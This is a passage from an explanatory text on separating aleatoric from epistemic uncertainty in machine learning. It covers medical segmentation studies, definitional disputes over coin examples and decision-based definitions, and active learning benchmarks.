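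They used medical images in which four or five specialists had independently outlined structures: lung nodules in CT scans, tumours behind the nose in MRI scans, and parts of the optic nerve in photographs of the retina. A network has to decide whether each pixel belongs to the structure, and the specialists' disagreement over a pixel is a direct measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

Christensen and colleagues tested 19 combinations of methods, each pairing a way to model the noise with a way to produce several models. They evaluated each combination on three tasks. The aleatoric estimate should match the disagreement between the doctors, the epistemic estimate should detect unusual images, such as blurred scans or photographs from a different camera, and the total uncertainty should reflect how often the prediction is wrong. For each task, they also checked whether the estimate that theory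 recommends did better than an alternative.

It did for most combinations and jobs, which is a better result than ValUES had reported. Ensembles did best overall. An ensemble of five ordinary networks had an average rank of 1.6 out of 19 on the tumours and 2.5 on the retina. On the lung scans its average rank was 4.8, behind the 3.7 of an ensemble of diffusion models, which generate several plausible outlines for each image.

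The separation was still incomplete. If it were complete, success at detecting unusual images would depend on how a combination produces its several models, not on how it models the noise. For methods other than ensembles, it depended on both, and this was clearest in the results for the lung scans. The lung scans are also a limited test of ambiguity, because the doctors mostly disagreed about whether there was a nodule and less about where its edge was.

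In every combination that used several models, the epistemic estimates averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric estimates, even on the unusual images. The total was therefore almost the same as the aleatoric part. The difference was larger for dropout than for ensembles. Multiplying the epistemic estimates by a constant before adding them did not help.

Christensen and colleagues attribute the small epistemic estimates to the models' failure to disagree. That is plausible for the unusual images, where ignorance should contribute more uncertainty. On familiar images, a small epistemic estimate could be correct, just as epistemic uncertainty makes up only 1% of the forecast variance for a laboratory with 100 readings. The study can compare the aleatoric estimate with the doctors' outlines, but it has no similar reference for the size of the epistemic estimate.

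## Whether uncertainty divides into reducible and irreducible

Every test of the distinction assumes that more data can reduce one part of a prediction's uncertainty but not the other. Critics object that the boundary depends on the model, that published definitions of the two parts contradict each other, or that no uncertainty is irreducible. Defenders accept much of this but reply that the distinction still helps people decide what to do next, such as which data to collect.

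### The boundary moves with the inputs

In the earlier example of routine and complicated patients, the noise variance is 6.25 for a model that doesn't have the patient's group as an input. If the hospital records each patient's group and the model uses it, the noise variance falls to 2.25. The other 4 came from the difference between the groups, which counts as noise only when the model lacks that input.

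Suppose the hospital has 20 records, ten from each group. The table gives the epistemic variance as σ²/n, where n is the number of records in each group that the model distinguishes. The last row adds an input unrelated to length of stay, such as whether the patient was born on an even date.

| Inputs | Records per group | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
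| None | 20 | 6.25 | 0.31 | 5% |
| Routine or complicated | 10 | 2.25 | 0.23 | 9% |
| The same, plus even or odd birth date | 5 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 17% |

Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with an example of two categories that overlap when the model has one input and separate cleanly when it has two. They conclude that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the inputs and models being considered. They also note that adding inputs generally lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit. In the table, the useful input lowers the epistemic variance too, because there is less noise to average out, but the epistemic share still rises with each input.

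In earthquake engineering, too, variability moves from the aleatory to the epistemic side as the procedures for predicting ground motion become more sophisticated (Douglas, 2017, *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction*). Two teams that study the same site with different models could therefore report different splits and both be right.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen build this dependence into their definition by calling an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it. A hospital that can't identify complicated cases in advance would call the extra variance of 4 aleatoric. If a doctor then proposes a test that identifies those cases, the extra variance becomes epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still consider the labels useful in practice.

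*JUCAL* suggests one such use. Before spending money, an organisation can compare the two parts to decide whether to collect more records or measure more about each case. In the first row of the table, the epistemic share is only 5%, so more records would hardly help, and the hospital should look for something else to measure. But the split can't show whether a useful input exists, because a hospital whose patients all had the same expected stay could get the same figures.

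### If nothing is random

A coin obeys the laws of mechanics, so someone who knew exactly how it left the thumb, how fast it was spinning and how the air was moving could work out which side would land up. Laplace's demon, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is an imaginary being with this kind of knowledge about everything. It would never be uncertain about a coin, a die or a hospital stay. On this view, randomness is only a name for what we don't know, and all uncertainty is epistemic.

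Physics doesn't settle whether the demon could exist. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics treat measurement results as truly random, while others are deterministic. But even a deterministic world can be impossible to predict. Suppose a small error in a gas molecule's path grows tenfold at every collision. To predict the molecule's position after 30 collisions, we would have to measure its starting position 10³⁰ times more precisely than we want to know its final position, and no instrument could do that.

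Determinism also leaves the mathematics of the split intact. We can write the outcome as an exact function

y = g(x, z)

where x stands for the measured inputs and z for everything that nobody measured, such as an infection the patient is about to catch. The true pattern f(x) is then the average of g(x, z) over all patients with the same x, and the noise is g(x, z) − f(x). More records improve the estimate of f, but they don't reveal z for the next patient. Both uncertainties come from ignorance, one about the general pattern and one about the details of a single case, and more records reduce only the uncertainty about the pattern.

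Engineers usually defend the distinction on such practical grounds. Li and colleagues describe their profession as "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality". They give the example of wind loads on a building. Engineers estimate the long-term statistics of these loads from historical data, and more years of data improve the estimate. The designer still can't know the strongest gust the building will face, and has to make it strong enough for a range of gusts, whether or not they are predictable in principle.

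### When more of the same data doesn't help

Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that enough data can explain away. Young gives a counterexample, which we can restate with two coins. Coin A is fair. Coin B has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The training data contain only flips of coin A, and the task is to predict a flip of coin B.

The uncertainty about coin B is 1 bit. None of it is aleatoric, because anyone who knew which type of coin it was would know the result. Mutual information, the usual epistemic measure, is therefore also 1 bit. It is still 1 bit after a million flips of coin A, which reveal nothing about coin B, but one flip of coin B reduces it to zero.

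Young uses this example to prove that epistemic uncertainty can't both equal the mutual information and always vanish with more training data. If it equals the mutual information, the uncertainty about coin B is entirely epistemic. But if epistemic uncertainty must always vanish with more training data, the uncertainty about coin B must be aleatoric, even though a single flip removes it.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds. The examples in the table are for a hospital that has operated on only a few people over ninety.

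| Kind | What removes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, even if the true pattern is known | The day one patient goes home |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data of the usual kind | The average stay after ninety, if the hospital still operates on such patients |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from another source | The average stay after ninety, if it no longer does |

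In the last case, the hospital could collect records of younger patients for years without learning what it needs, but it might find the answer at once in another hospital's records.

The coin example is extreme because coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and the training data never include coin B. Young also works out milder versions. If coin B instead lands heads with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, the epistemic part is 0.53 bits, and flips of coin A still don't reduce it. On average, one flip of coin B reduces it to 0.21 bits, and five flips reduce it to 0.02.

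Now suppose that one training example in a thousand is a flip of coin B. Enough training data will remove the epistemic uncertainty, as the usual definition requires. But after 500 examples there is a 61% chance that none of them came from coin B, so on average most of the uncertainty remains.

New data can create epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two fair coins have landed out of sight and we want to predict the second. Knowing how the first landed would not help, so if the first coin is the only thing we could learn about, the mutual information is zero. Then we learn that the two coins match. The second coin is still 50% likely to show heads, but knowing the first would now tell us the second, so the whole bit of uncertainty has become epistemic. In one of Young's simulations, two candidate models differed only outside the range of the data. The epistemic uncertainty about a point just outside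 that range rose by about 25% as the number of observations inside it grew from 2 to 32.

An obvious objection is that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some possible data. Young replies that this concedes the point, because reducibility then depends on which data someone can collect. Young also argues that researchers follow the strict definition in practice, for example when they validate an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by checking that it falls as the training set grows.

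The reply is fair to Kendall and Gal's wording, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman wrote only that additional information can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty, and a flip of coin B would count as such information. The example also does little to undermine mutual information as a guide to collecting data. Mutual information is zero for coin A and 1 bit for coin B, so a system that could choose its next observation would correctly flip coin B. It would be a mistake to respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the usual data.

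### Definitions that contradict each other

Researchers who use the same terms but define them differently also disagree about coin B. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 ICLR Blogposts article by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, describes a learner that has narrowed the chance of heads to either exactly 0 or exactly 1. How much epistemic uncertainty remains depends on how the term is defined.

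| Epistemic uncertainty is | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much the plausible models disagree | As high as possible |
| How many models are still plausible | Close to zero |
| How far the case is from the training data | It depends on how many similar cases the data contain |

Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict as well. If a straight-line model is fitted to a curved pattern, the mismatch causes error that remains even with unlimited data. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others call it epistemic because a better type of model could.

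In the earlier bank account example, a researcher who defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variation that the best straight line leaves unexplained would report a variance of about 1,640, while one who defines it as variation around the true pattern would report about 230.

The article also cites a remark by Gruber and colleagues that even a linear model's prediction interval doesn't divide into two parts that add up. This is true of the interval's width, but the variances do add, as the formula for a fitted line showed. This disagreement comes from the choice between width and variance as the measure of uncertainty, whereas no change of measure would reconcile the answers about coin B.

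Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace much of the confusion to the use of two words for at least seven quantities. They find that influential papers use "aleatoric uncertainty" for all of the following:

- the randomness in the process that produced the training data
- the randomness in the data used to evaluate the model
- the uncertainty that the model would have after unlimited data
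- the average entropy of the predictions that its plausible versions make now

Suppose a model learns from flips of a fair coin and is then tested on a bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The randomness is 1 bit per flip in the training data and 0.47 bits in the test data. After unlimited flips of the fair coin, the model's uncertainty about the next flip would be 1 bit. Before the first flip, if the model gives every chance of heads equal weight, the entropy of a flip averaged over those chances is 0.72 bits. Each figure is a correct measure of a different quantity.

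"Epistemic uncertainty" can mean doubt about a model's weights, the fall in uncertainty that unlimited data would bring, or the mutual information. Doubt about the weights may not affect predictions. If a prediction depends only on the sum of two weights, the data may establish that the sum is 5 without ever determining either weight.

The ICLR article recommends that researchers say exactly what they mean by "epistemic" and "aleatoric" and start from the task that an uncertainty estimate has to serve. It doesn't recommend dropping the two terms.

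### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues turn that advice into a definition. They measure uncertainty by the loss that a person expects from the best available action:

uncertainty = lowest expected loss among the possible actions

Variance and entropy are the two special cases described earlier, but the definition also works for losses that match neither.

For example, a doctor thinks that a patient has a 30% chance of an infection. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1, and failing to treat an infected one has a loss of 4. The expected loss is 0.7 if the doctor treats the patient and 1.2 if the doctor does nothing. The doctor should therefore treat the patient, and the uncertainty is the expected loss of that choice, 0.7.

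The value of new data is the amount by which it lowers this figure on average:

expected reduction = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the new data

Suppose a test gives the right answer for 90% of infected patients and 90% of healthy ones. If the doctor treats only after a positive result, the expected loss is 0.19, with 0.07 from treating healthy patients and 0.12 from missing infected ones. The test therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.51.

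If the patient's chance of infection is 1%, the doctor does nothing, and the uncertainty is 0.04. A positive test would raise the chance to about 8%, which is still too low to justify treatment. The test can't change the decision, so it doesn't reduce the uncertainty, although it would lower the entropy on average.

Under this definition, the expected reduction in uncertainty explicitly depends on the source of the new data. For someone who has to predict coin B, the expected reduction is zero if the new data are flips of coin A, and complete if they include a flip of coin B. The reducible part of the uncertainty is the reduction expected from unlimited data from a stated source, and the rest is irreducible. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction expected from a realistic amount.

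Their approach has practical difficulties, which they acknowledge. It can be hard to say how bad each mistake would be. Estimating the value of uncollected data also requires predicting what the data will look like, and this prediction usually comes from the same model that is in doubt. For example, a hospital that has misjudged how much its oldest patients vary will also misjudge how much it could learn from ten more of them.

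### Choosing which cases to label

In active learning, an algorithm repeatedly chooses examples for people to label and then retrains. It can waste labels on noise if it chooses examples by their total uncertainty.

Suppose a hospital has 100 records of one group of patients, with a noise variance of 9, and four records of another group, with a noise variance of 1. The total variance is 9.09 for the first group and 1.25 for the second, so an algorithm that selects data by total uncertainty would select more records from the first group. A hundred more would lower that group's epistemic variance from 0.09 to 0.045. A hundred more from the second group would lower its epistemic variance from 0.25 to about 0.01, a reduction more than five times as large.

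For this reason, Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, proposed choosing examples by epistemic uncertainty. They reported promising results, but had to estimate that uncertainty. Khorasani and colleagues, who could calculate it exactly for their generated images, compared three ways of choosing images from a generator built on ImageNet: at random, by the entropy of the model's prediction, and by the exact epistemic error. With the same number of labels, choosing by epistemic error raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing by entropy. It also needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same intermediate level of performance.

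On the simpler images of cats, dogs and wild animals, which contain almost no noise, all three strategies ended with about 97% to 98% accuracy. Choosing images by epistemic error reduced that error fastest, but accuracy dipped at first while the model trained on difficult images.

These results show how useful the distinction could be to someone who knew the epistemic uncertainty. In practice nobody does, because calculating it this way requires the true probabilities that the model is trained to estimate.

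The advantage largely disappears when estimates are used. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested about twenty methods on three data sets in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty estimation. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over all rounds of labelling. Margin sampling chooses the examples whose two most probable categories are closest in probability, so it follows total uncertainty and needs only one ordinary network.

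| How the algorithm chose examples | Letters | Artificial data | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, at random | 93.4 | 87.5 | 79.4 |
| One network, margin sampling | 95.9 | 89.0 | 81.5 |
| Ensemble, epistemic estimate | 96.0 | 78.3 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble, total uncertainty | 95.9 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| Dropout, epistemic estimate | 96.2 | 65.5 | 81.7 |
| Dropout, total uncertainty | 96.3 | 82.2 | 81.7 |

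For these two methods, the epistemic estimate was never clearly better than total uncertainty, and it was much worse on the artificial data. Every method that chose examples by an epistemic estimate did worse on that data than a single network trained on randomly chosen examples. On the photographs, ensembles trained on random examples did about as well as a single network with margin sampling, so the ensemble's lead there comes mostly from its better predictions.

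Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between categories, where new labels are useful. They also point out that a strategy can only be as good as the estimate it uses, so the failure may lie in the estimates rather than the principle. The CIFAR-10 photographs have little label noise. If the noise is about the same everywhere, adding it to the epistemic part doesn't change which examples rank highest, so separating the two doesn't improve the selection.

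Human preferences are a harder case, because people disagree much more about some examples than about others. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes strategies for choosing which summaries people should judge, in order to train a model that predicts their preferences. With 4,096 judgements, none of the strategies did significantly better than random choice. The paper conjectures that noise in the judgements was often large enough to mask the epistemic uncertainty. That could explain why choosing the least certain predictions failed. But another strategy, which chose the examples on which an ensemble disagreed most, should have avoided the noise, and it also failed. The ensemble's disagreement may have been a poor estimate of what the model had left to learn.
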